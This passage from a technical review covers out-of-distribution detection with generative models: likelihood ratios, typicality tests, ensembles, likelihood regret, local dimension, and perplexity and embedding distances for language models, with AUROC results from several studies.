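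Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, but the user must still choose a compressor. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 did best of the three, at 0.974. Modern compressors are not always better references, and the user cannot tell which one to use without knowing what the unfamiliar images will be.

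### A reference that sees only nearby pixels

If local detail dominates the likelihood, a model of local detail alone is an obvious reference. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh built one by changing PixelCNN so that it predicts each pixel only from the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. In an ordinary PixelCNN, each further layer combines information from a wider area. In their version, only the first layer combines information from neighbouring positions, and later layers process each position separately, so the window never grows. The images it generates have plausible textures but show nothing recognisable.

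The local model trained on CIFAR-10 encodes SVHN exactly as well as the full one, at 2.13 bits per dimension. What the full model has learned about larger structure is worth 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits per image, and nothing on house numbers. This is direct evidence for the view that shared local detail causes the reversal, and it also explains why the ratio works so well:

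| Training and OOD data | Full PixelCNN, likelihood | Ratio to local model |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot characters | 0.361 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh interpret the ratio as the likelihood, up to a constant, under a model of everything except local detail. They consider this better founded than training on mutated inputs, since not every image divides neatly into a background and an object. The local model is also trained on the original training images, so it requires no extra data or choice of compressor.

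These AUROCs come from only four pairs, all with plainly different subjects. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because those datasets share some classes with CIFAR-10. The tests also don't include familiar subjects with unfamiliar texture, such as photographs with heavy film grain. The ratio would probably do poorly on such images, because it discards the local evidence that would distinguish them.

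### Sentences with substituted words

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) were the first to apply the method to language, in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. Their inputs were short requests to a digital assistant, which has to recognise requests it isn't designed to handle. They adapted the mutation procedure by replacing random words in the training sentences, then trained a small LSTM on the result as the background model. They drew the replacement words uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

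Researchers often create OOD requests by withholding some of a dataset's categories from training. Gangal and colleagues instead built a dataset called ROSTD by having people write about 4,600 new requests, after showing them examples of everything the assistant could handle. The requests had to be grammatical and sensible, so that a detector could not succeed merely by recognising gibberish. Other annotators then checked that each request was outside what the assistant could handle. The likelihood ratio clearly outperformed plain likelihood, and OOD requests were harder to detect in ROSTD than when they came from withheld categories.

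Gangal and colleagues found that using the assistant's category labels further improved detection of OOD requests. They used a generative classifier, which learns a separate distribution over sentences for each category. They scored each sentence by its likelihood under the weighted sum of these distributions, or by the ratio of that likelihood to a background model's.

### The pretrained model under a fine-tuned one

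Many specialised language models are fine-tuned from a general model trained on a vast corpus. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the general model as the reference. If it approximates human language as a whole, it models unfamiliar texts much better than a uniform distribution does. Anyone who has both models can compute the likelihood ratio without further training.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models and compared the ratio with plain likelihood and other methods. For near-OOD requests, they also reran earlier methods on the same data. The AUROCs below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last column is for an embedding-distance method that uses category labels:

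| Dataset | Word-substitution ratio (Gangal and colleagues) | Llama, likelihood | Llama, ratio | Embedding distance with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio is the best method that doesn't use labels on all three datasets. Labels help most on CLINC150, which has 150 familiar categories. There, a threshold on the Llama ratio that catches 95% of OOD requests would also flag 38% of familiar ones.

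Jin and colleagues reported in 2022 that the same kind of ratio, computed with GPT-2, did worse than their own method based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar texts close together. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's small size and limited training data. Their own ratio beat Jin and colleagues' method when they reran it, which makes a role for scale plausible. It doesn't establish one, because they report no GPT-2 results for comparison, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as the smaller one.

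The gap between plain likelihood and the ratio is larger in the far-OOD results. With posts from online newsgroups as the familiar texts, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 for sentences from film reviews, and the ratio had 1.000. This reversal happens because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare totals for whole texts instead of averages per token.

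Differences in length can also make the ratio look better than it is. If fine-tuning raises log-likelihood by 0.3 bits per token, the total gain is 90 bits for a 300-token post but only 6 bits for an equally familiar 20-token sentence, so the sentence would look OOD only because it is short. Length can't explain the whole result, because the ratio also reached 1.000 on full-length film reviews, where plain likelihood reached 0.755. A distance computed from a pretrained model's embeddings does about equally well on these datasets, so they are too easy to show which good method is better.

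The likelihood ratio did much worse on questions to specialised chatbots. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, with mathematics problems as the familiar inputs. When computed on the question alone, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.130 for general yes-or-no questions, which means it usually ranked them as more familiar than the mathematics problems. The researchers argue that short questions contain too little information, but that would explain an AUROC near 0.5 rather than such a strong reversal.

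Their remedy is to let the fine-tuned model answer and to include the answer in the score, because its answers to unfamiliar questions are often absurd. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30. There are several ways to use the answer, however, and they disagree:

| Familiar and OOD questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer given the question |
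|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, general yes-or-no questions | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics, everyday practical problems | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Law, general yes-or-no questions | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law, everyday practical problems | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Scoring the answer given the question works best for mathematics, but for law it ranks inputs almost exactly backwards. Only the answer-only score stays above chance throughout, though an AUROC of 0.614 is of little practical use. A detector whose score was chosen on the mathematics model would accept nearly every unfamiliar question when applied to the legal model.

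### When the subtraction removes the signal

If the reference model is too similar to the main model, subtracting its likelihood leaves little or no signal. In Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's results for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the full model saves an average of 0.39 bits per dimension on clothes and 0.04 on digits when the local model's window extends only one pixel in each direction. With a five-pixel window in each direction, the savings are 0.10 and 0.01, so the gap between the two collections shrinks from 0.35 bits to 0.09. If the window covered the whole image, the two models would be identical and every input would have a log-likelihood ratio of zero.

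Mutation rates have a useful range for the same reason. Ren and colleagues found that detection of new bacteria was worse when the mutation rate and the weight penalty were both very small, because the background model then learned the same patterns as the main one. Detection was also worse when both were too large and the background model learned nothing informative. At a mutation rate of 1, the mutated data would be uniformly random and a perfect background model would give every input the same probability, so the ratio would rank inputs exactly as plain likelihood does.

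Plain likelihood already tends to rank unfamiliar inputs correctly when they are more complex than the training data, but a correction designed for simple inputs can undo this, as it did for the fair coin. For TinyImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, subtracting the FLIF code length lowered PixelCNN++'s AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589. These images compress poorly, so subtracting their long code lengths also removes part of the evidence that they are unfamiliar.

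Finally, an input may be strange to the reference as well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on legitimate messages only and tested them on four collections of spam. The AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter model are:

| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (email) | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Enron (email) | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 |

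The ratio detects spam far better than plain likelihood on two of the email collections, but worse on text messages. Spammers often misspell words in text messages to evade filters, and these misspellings are improbable under both the general and the fine-tuned model, so the subtraction removes the best clue. SpamAssassin's emails contain technical headers that are also unlike ordinary prose. The two methods have almost equal AUROCs on SpamAssassin, but catching 95% of the spam means flagging 30% of the legitimate messages with the ratio and only 10% with plain likelihood.

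Fine-tuning the reference model on actual spam raised the AUROC for text messages from 0.866 to 1.000. The reference model then learns the unfamiliar source from examples, but likelihood methods were meant to work without such OOD data.

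## Do tests for typical likelihood, model disagreement or local dimension repair the score?

A likelihood ratio depends on how well a reference model fits inputs not seen in advance. Four other corrections need no reference model. One flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low, and another penalises inputs on which separately trained models disagree. A third measures how much the likelihood rises when part of the model is refitted to the input, and the fourth adds a condition on local dimension. Each has corrected well-known reversals in at least one set of experiments, but an attempt to replicate the result for model disagreement failed. Two of the four methods have no direct counterpart for token sequences.

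### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test for batches of M inputs:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training inputs, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M inputs, with replacement, from familiar data held out of training, and record how far each batch's average lies from the training average.
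3. Choose a margin that covers 99% of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies outside the margin in either direction.

The first three steps happen before deployment. At run time, the test computes only the likelihood of each input and a sum, and the sum adds almost no computation.

Let one input be 100 tosses of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Every extra tail raises the loss by the same amount, so testing the loss is equivalent to counting tails. Sequences from the coin contain ten tails on average, and just over 99% of them contain between 2 and 18. The test accepts sequences in that range and flags the all-heads sequence, which would be the most normal input if scored by likelihood alone.

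A coin that lands heads 95% of the time is harder to detect. It averages five tails per 100 tosses, which is within the margin, so the test flags only about 4% of its sequences. For the average of a batch of ten sequences, the margin shrinks from eight tails to about 2.4, because the random variation of an average falls with the square root of the batch size. The two coins still differ by five tails on average, so the test flags more than 99.9% of the batches.

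The image results show the same dependence on batch size. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged, with false alarms on familiar batches at 5% or less:

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
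| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The test detects both classic reversals every time with batches of ten images, but often fails with batches of two. A large batch helps only if the whole batch comes from the unfamiliar source. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of ten seldom contains more than one, and a single all-heads sequence among nine real ones lowers the average number of tails by only one. The test is therefore better suited to detecting a failed sensor or a changed data feed than to screening individual inputs.

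Choi and colleagues tried a typicality score for single images. A flow should map familiar images to Gaussian codes about 55 units from the centre, so they scored each image by how much its code's distance from the centre differed from that value. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for CelebA faces. Glow had mapped all three datasets too close to the centre, at average distances between 42 and 54, so the theoretical distance was wrong even for the CIFAR-10 images. The batch test avoids this problem by measuring the average on real training images.

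### Sources that pass the typicality test

A machine that endlessly repeats nine heads and one tail produces exactly ten tails in every sequence of 100. Its loss therefore equals the real coin's average loss, so a typicality test will miss it at any batch size. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect a source whose typical set lies inside the model's.

Averaging can also hide inputs that would fail on their own. A sequence with no tails and one with 20 both fall outside the margin for single sequences, but a batch with equal numbers of each averages ten tails and passes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of likelihoods instead of the average, would catch this mixture in a large enough batch. For Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 89% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25, compared with 74% for the typicality test, but none of the batches of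 two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still misses any source whose likelihoods have the same distribution as those of in-distribution data.

Matches of this kind occur with real images. The PixelCNN trained on clothes gives NotMNIST letters likelihoods that overlap almost perfectly with those of the clothes. A test that compares how the likelihood changes with each pixel, rather than the likelihood itself, flagged every batch of ten letters, so the trained model does contain information that separates letters from clothes. But the same test flagged only 27% of the digit batches. For Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images have an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces do. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images.

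The test uses only log-likelihoods, so it applies unchanged to text, DNA and other token sequences. It could catch repetitive sequences whose loss is suspiciously low. A long text averages over many tokens, much as a batch averages over images. But familiar texts also differ in subject and style, and that variation doesn't disappear with length. Average loss varies more among short texts, so the margin would have to depend on length.

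### Disagreement between models

Since training leaves a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs largely open, separately trained models might agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Choi and colleagues trained five models from different starting points and combined their log-likelihoods into the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

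The score uses the mean and variance over the five models, and a low score suggests that the input is OOD. Any improvement has to come from the variance, because averaging the likelihoods of several Glow models barely changes the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

The disagreement between models need not be large to reverse the order. In the Glow figures given earlier, the natural log-likelihood of house numbers is about 2,300 units per image higher than that of CIFAR-10 photographs. If the five models' values had a standard deviation of 50 units on house numbers and 10 on photographs, the variances would be 2,500 and 100, and the difference of 2,400 would outweigh the house numbers' advantage. A standard deviation of 50 units is about 1% of a house number's log-likelihood.

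Choi and colleagues reported these AUROCs:

| Model and training images | Test images | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot characters | 0.568 | 0.796 |

The ensemble also detected images that the researchers had altered to raise their likelihood. A single variational autoencoder (VAE) almost always ranked these images as more normal than familiar ones. On credit-card fraud, the ensemble added almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.946.

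Choi and colleagues were surprised by the SVHN result, because WAIC doesn't test for typicality. They fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and found that WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. They suggest that the likelihood a model assigns to SVHN's house numbers depends heavily on the model's starting point and settings.

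Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With five of their own Glow models, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher, so the reversal remained. Neither the other group's optimiser nor its early stopping made a difference. Nothing in training forces models to disagree about unfamiliar images, and if they all rely on the same local detail, they may well give SVHN images similar likelihoods. The near-identical rankings that Schirrmeister and colleagues found across Glow models make this plausible, although models can rank images alike and still assign them different likelihoods.

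An ensemble of five models requires five training runs, plus five likelihood computations for each input. This is practical for small image models but not for large language models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning one language model five times would take less compute, but the copies would share most of what they had learned and might make the same errors.

The formula applies to token sequences, but its penalty per token grows with their length. Suppose the average loss per token has a standard deviation of 0.1 across models. For a text of 100 tokens, the total log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, a penalty of 1 per token. For 1,000 tokens, the variance is 10,000, or 10 per token, so long familiar texts would look unfamiliar. Dividing the log-likelihoods by length first reduces the variance to 0.01, too little to matter beside a typical loss of 2 or 3 per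 token. Anyone using the score on text would have to choose a different weight for the variance.

### Refitting the encoder to one input

In a VAE, the decoder predicts the pixels from a short code, and the encoder learns to produce good codes for familiar images. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, measure how far its code for a new image falls short of the best one available. They keep the decoder fixed, adjust the encoder for several steps to raise the likelihood of that one image, and compute

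regret(x) = log-likelihood with the refitted encoder − log-likelihood with the original encoder

A high regret suggests that the image is OOD. Suppose the log-likelihood of a shoe picture rises from −1,500 to −1,490 and that of a digit rises from −1,000 to −930. The digit is more likely both before and after, but its regret is 70 and the shoe's is only 10.

The AUROCs below are for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The compressor ratio is the correction from Serrà and colleagues with PNG, and in the last column the decoder was refitted along with the encoder:

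| Test images | Likelihood | Compressor ratio | Regret | Regret, decoder refitted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.322 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

Regret is the only score in the table that stays well above chance throughout, though it is mediocre on faces and scenes. The compressor ratio fails on noise because a VAE separates noise from photographs much less than other models do, by an average of 1.86 bits per dimension compared with 6.60 for PixelCNN. Noise also compresses very badly, so subtracting its long code length more than cancels this small gap.

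The last column shows why the method depends on the VAE's structure. A code is too short to describe every pixel, so refitting the encoder can improve an image's likelihood only within the range of pictures that the decoder has learned to produce. If the decoder is refitted too, the model can memorise the image. In the extreme case, each image would have a probability of 1 after refitting, and so a log-likelihood of zero. The regret would then equal the original negative log-likelihood, which is the score the method was meant to correct. For SVHN, faces and scenes, the figures in the last column are within 0.03 of those for plain likelihood. The figures for noise differ more, presumably because noise is too irregular to memorise in a few steps.

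A plain autoregressive model has no code for each input, only weights, and refitting those to a single text runs into the same problem of memorisation. Xiao and colleagues believe the idea could extend to other models if someone identified a suitable part to refit. In a language model, this might be a short learned prefix, with the weights held fixed. The prefix length and the number of refitting steps would then determine how much the likelihood of any text could rise, and it might also rise a great deal for unusual but familiar texts.

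Refitting has to happen for every input at run time. Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.3 seconds per image for a small VAE, about as long as their likelihood estimate takes. Each refitting step requires a backward pass through the network, which would take far more compute in a large language model.

### Requiring a high local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues add a threshold for local dimension to the ordinary likelihood threshold, so their detector accepts an image only if its log-likelihood and estimated local dimension are both high. A high likelihood with a low dimension suggests that the image lies in one of the thin regions that hold almost no probability, so the detector flags it.

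For a flow, the estimated local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the image changes by more than a cut-off when the values of its Gaussian code change slightly. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to many copies of the image and computes the direction in which the model would move each copy to make it more likely. These directions should point straight back to the surface on which the images lie, so the number of independent ones is the number of directions that lead off the surface. Subtracting this from the number of values in the image gives the local dimension.

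No single cut-off worked for every dataset. Kamkari and colleagues therefore adjust it until the average estimate for 80 training images matches that of an older method based on neighbouring images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.936 for SVHN, while two fixed cut-offs gave 0.730 and 0.737. The calibration uses no OOD data. The AUROCs for both kinds of model are:

| Training and OOD images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both thresholds |
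|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The second threshold largely removes the strong reversals but hardly helps with CIFAR-100, whose images presumably have about the same local dimension as those of CIFAR-10. Both thresholds are necessary. Dimension alone detects SVHN as well as both thresholds together with the CIFAR-10 flow, but its AUROC is 0.014 when the two datasets are swapped, because the out-of-distribution images, now from CIFAR-10, then have the higher dimension.

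The last row also shows that the ratio corrections can worsen detection where plain likelihood works well. When Kamkari and colleagues applied them to the flow trained on SVHN, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.987 to 0.771 with a compressor and to 0.302 with a background model. Most papers miss this kind of drop because they test only the direction in which plain likelihood fails.

However, Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC in a way that favours their own method. They try up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the highest recall at each false positive rate. The dimension threshold can be set so low that it has no effect, so adding it can hardly lower the AUROC. Finding the best pair also requires knowing which images are OOD. A user without OOD examples would have to set both thresholds from familiar images alone, and could get worse results than the table suggests.

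The dimension estimate takes a lot of computation. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the flow version needs a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of derivatives. The diffusion version evaluates the network more than 3,072 times, because it needs more noisy copies than the image has values.

It also requires a continuous density. The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token, so a language model's likelihood has no derivative with respect to its input tokens, and the usual estimates don't apply. PixelCNN has the same problem because its colour values are also discrete.

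One could convert each text into an embedding, a vector of continuous values, fit a flow to the embeddings, and use the flow's likelihood for detection instead of the language model's. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection*, tested plain flow likelihood on embeddings from five text collections. The AUROCs ranged from 0.501 for film reviews to 0.759 for news articles, and on four of the five collections likelihood beat all six other deep-learning methods they tried. Detection was weak, but none of the rankings were reversed, so a dimension threshold would have little to correct on these collections.

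## Does perplexity detect text from an unfamiliar domain?

Perplexity detects some unfamiliar text almost perfectly but misses other unfamiliar text altogether. A small language model trained on a broad corpus gives tweets much higher perplexity than its training text, but gives company annual reports nearly the same perplexity as its training text. When a model summarises or translates a text, the perplexity of its output is a weaker sign that the input was unfamiliar. In some tests, output perplexity is lower for unfamiliar domains than for the familiar one.

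### Perplexity of the input and of the output

A language model can compute p(x), the probability of an input text x. A summariser or translator computes p(y | x), the probability of its output y given the input x. Both probabilities give a perplexity, and papers often call either one just "perplexity".

The probability of an input x and output y together is p(x) × p(y | x), and only p(x) measures how unusual the input is. Encoder–decoder models, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output, compute only p(y | x), so output perplexity is the score available without extra computation.

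The perplexity of a model's output depends on the probability the model assigns to each token it writes, and a bad output can have high probability. Suppose an ordinary news article leaves a summariser with four equally probable choices at every step. The loss is then 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 4. If a strange input triggers a stock sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits per token and the perplexity is 1.11. Beam search, which translation systems often use, adds to the problem because it keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step, so the text being scored was already selected for its high probability.

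In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news and found that it often summarised CNN articles with the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted".

### Output perplexity in summaries and translations

Ren had also led the 2019 work on likelihood ratios. In the later study, Ren's team fine-tuned PEGASUS, an encoder–decoder model, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They treated news from other publishers as near-OOD, and Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues as far-OOD. The other news overlapped much more with XSum in its word sequences than the far-OOD text did, which supported this division.

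Output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the summariser's perplexity tended to be slightly lower for them than for BBC articles. The AUROC was 0.665 for Newsroom, a collection from 38 publications, and ranged from 0.800 to 0.909 for the conversational texts. The conversational results are useful but unremarkable, given how much those texts differ from news.

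None of the team's other scores based on output probabilities beat chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging the probability of each chosen token gave 0.343. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off gave 0.497 and took ten times as much computation.

The team also trained an English-to-French translator on WMT15, a standard translation benchmark, and tested it on other news text and on text from five specialised domains. Output perplexity had an AUROC below 0.4 on four of the five specialised domains.

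Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated both experiments. The summariser gave nearly the same result as before, with an AUROC of 0.417 for CNN and the Daily Mail. The translator did not:

| Test texts | Output perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Output perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.913 |
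| Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| News discussions, 2015 | 0.494 | 0.734 |

The two translation models had the same basic architecture and training corpus, but Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps, while the earlier team used 2 million. The teams also used different optimisers. Neither study isolates the cause of the reversed rankings for computing texts and subtitles, but the task and architecture alone don't explain them.

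Hofmann and colleagues explain why perplexity worked better for their translator than for their summariser. A source sentence strongly constrains its translation, whereas an article allows many good summaries. A summariser may therefore spread probability over several good next words, which raises perplexity even when the article is familiar. This explanation fits their results, but it can't account for the earlier translator's failures, because that task was also translation.

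### Measuring distance between embeddings

Ren and colleagues proposed using the model's internal vectors instead. The encoder produces one vector for each input token, and averaging them gives a single embedding z for the whole text. The Mahalanobis distance compares z with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Suppose they have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A text 10 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 10²/100, or 1. The same displacement in the second direction gives 10²/1, or 100, because the training texts hardly vary that way. (This form leaves the distance squared.)

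The Mahalanobis distance is itself a kind of likelihood score. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the negative log-density of an embedding z is half its Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The Gaussian is a much simpler model than a language model, but it works on features from which the network has already removed much of the surface detail.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to embeddings of general text:

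RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Relative distance adapts the likelihood ratio to embeddings by subtracting a text's distance from a Gaussian fitted to general web text from its distance from the in-domain Gaussian. The general Gaussian serves as the baseline, as the pretrained model does for a fine-tuned one. For example, a BBC article might have a distance of 1,000 from the BBC Gaussian and 1,100 from the general one, for a relative distance of −100. Another publisher's article might have distances of 1,050 and 1,000, for a relative distance of +50. The two articles would differ by only 50 in distance from the BBC Gaussian but by 150 in relative distance.

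Both scores also work on the output, using the vectors that the decoder computes for the words it writes. The AUROCs for the BBC summariser are:

| Test texts | Output perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | MD, output | RMD, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
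| Forum threads | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Every distance beats output perplexity on every collection, and subtracting the general distance helps most with news from other publishers. Ren and colleagues suggest that output distances work well here because bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from good ones.

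A simple classifier trained to separate embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web text did even better on the near-OOD news, with an AUROC of 0.997 for CNN and the Daily Mail when applied to the input. However, it gave similar scores to other news and chat dialogues, while the relative distance scores for other news fell between those for BBC articles and those for chat dialogues. This makes the relative distance useful for accepting slightly unfamiliar inputs while refusing very unfamiliar ones.

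Hofmann and colleagues also found that distances have an advantage in summarisation, but a smaller one than Ren and colleagues had reported. Their output Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.627 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.944 in the earlier work. The two teams may have fitted the output Gaussian to different texts. Ren and colleagues used human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues' description suggests that they used model-generated ones.

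### Legal text

Ren and colleagues could not distinguish legal texts from the translator's training domain with any score they tried. The AUROC was 0.511 for the input Mahalanobis distance and 0.389 for the relative one. Replacing the general text with sentences from another web corpus left most results almost unchanged but lowered the AUROC for law to 0.269.

Legal texts share a lot of wording with the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training domain. Overlap in longer word sequences was nearly as high as for the held-out text. The background correction makes detection worse because legal sentences resemble the training data more closely than general web text does.

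The translator also handled legal text well. Its legal translations averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out familiar text and 0.491 for the Koran. The legal result is a failure if the goal is to identify where a text came from, but a user who wants to avoid bad translations would have no reason to reject the legal text.

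### Deciding when to withhold an output

Ren and colleagues therefore also tested how well the scores predict quality. In what they call selective generation, the system withholds an output if its predicted quality is low. They had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections, and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ. This is the share of summary pairs that the score puts in the same order as the ratings, minus the share that it puts in the opposite order.

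For BBC articles, output perplexity had a τ of 0.256. Excluding ties, the better of two summaries had the lower perplexity about 63% of the time. For chat dialogues, τ fell to 0.068, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 100 summaries. Perplexity is thus least informative about quality on the inputs that the summariser handles worst.

The output's relative distance has nearly the opposite strengths to perplexity. Its τ was 0.053 within BBC articles but 0.385 across all four collections, where perplexity's was 0.300. It helps predict that a chat dialogue is likely to get a worse summary than a news article, but it is little help in identifying the better of two BBC summaries. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores gave a τ of 0.415.

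For translation, combining perplexity with the relative distance of the input in a similar way raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361. Perplexity alone was a better basis than distance for withholding up to about 65% of translations, and distance was better beyond that. With the combined score, translations of the Koran, noisy Reddit comments and subtitles were withheld first, and those of legal texts were among the last.

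### Input perplexity in a broad language model

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small language model that predicts the next token of any text and can therefore compute the perplexity of the input itself. Its training corpus, the Pile, contains web pages, books, scientific papers, code and much else. The OOD texts came from five sources. The AUROCs are:

| Test texts | Input perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
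|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beats the two established distances on every source except annual reports. It also comes close to AP-OOD, the method the paper introduces, on every source except 4chan posts and annual reports.

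None of these scores would reliably filter all five sources. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts would also accept, on average, 59% of unfamiliar ones with perplexity, 56% with AP-OOD, and 76% with the Mahalanobis distance. With perplexity, it would accept only 3% of tweets but 87% of annual reports.

AP-OOD changes how the token vectors combine into a distance. The Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w₁, w₂ and so on:

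MD(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z − wⱼ · μ)²

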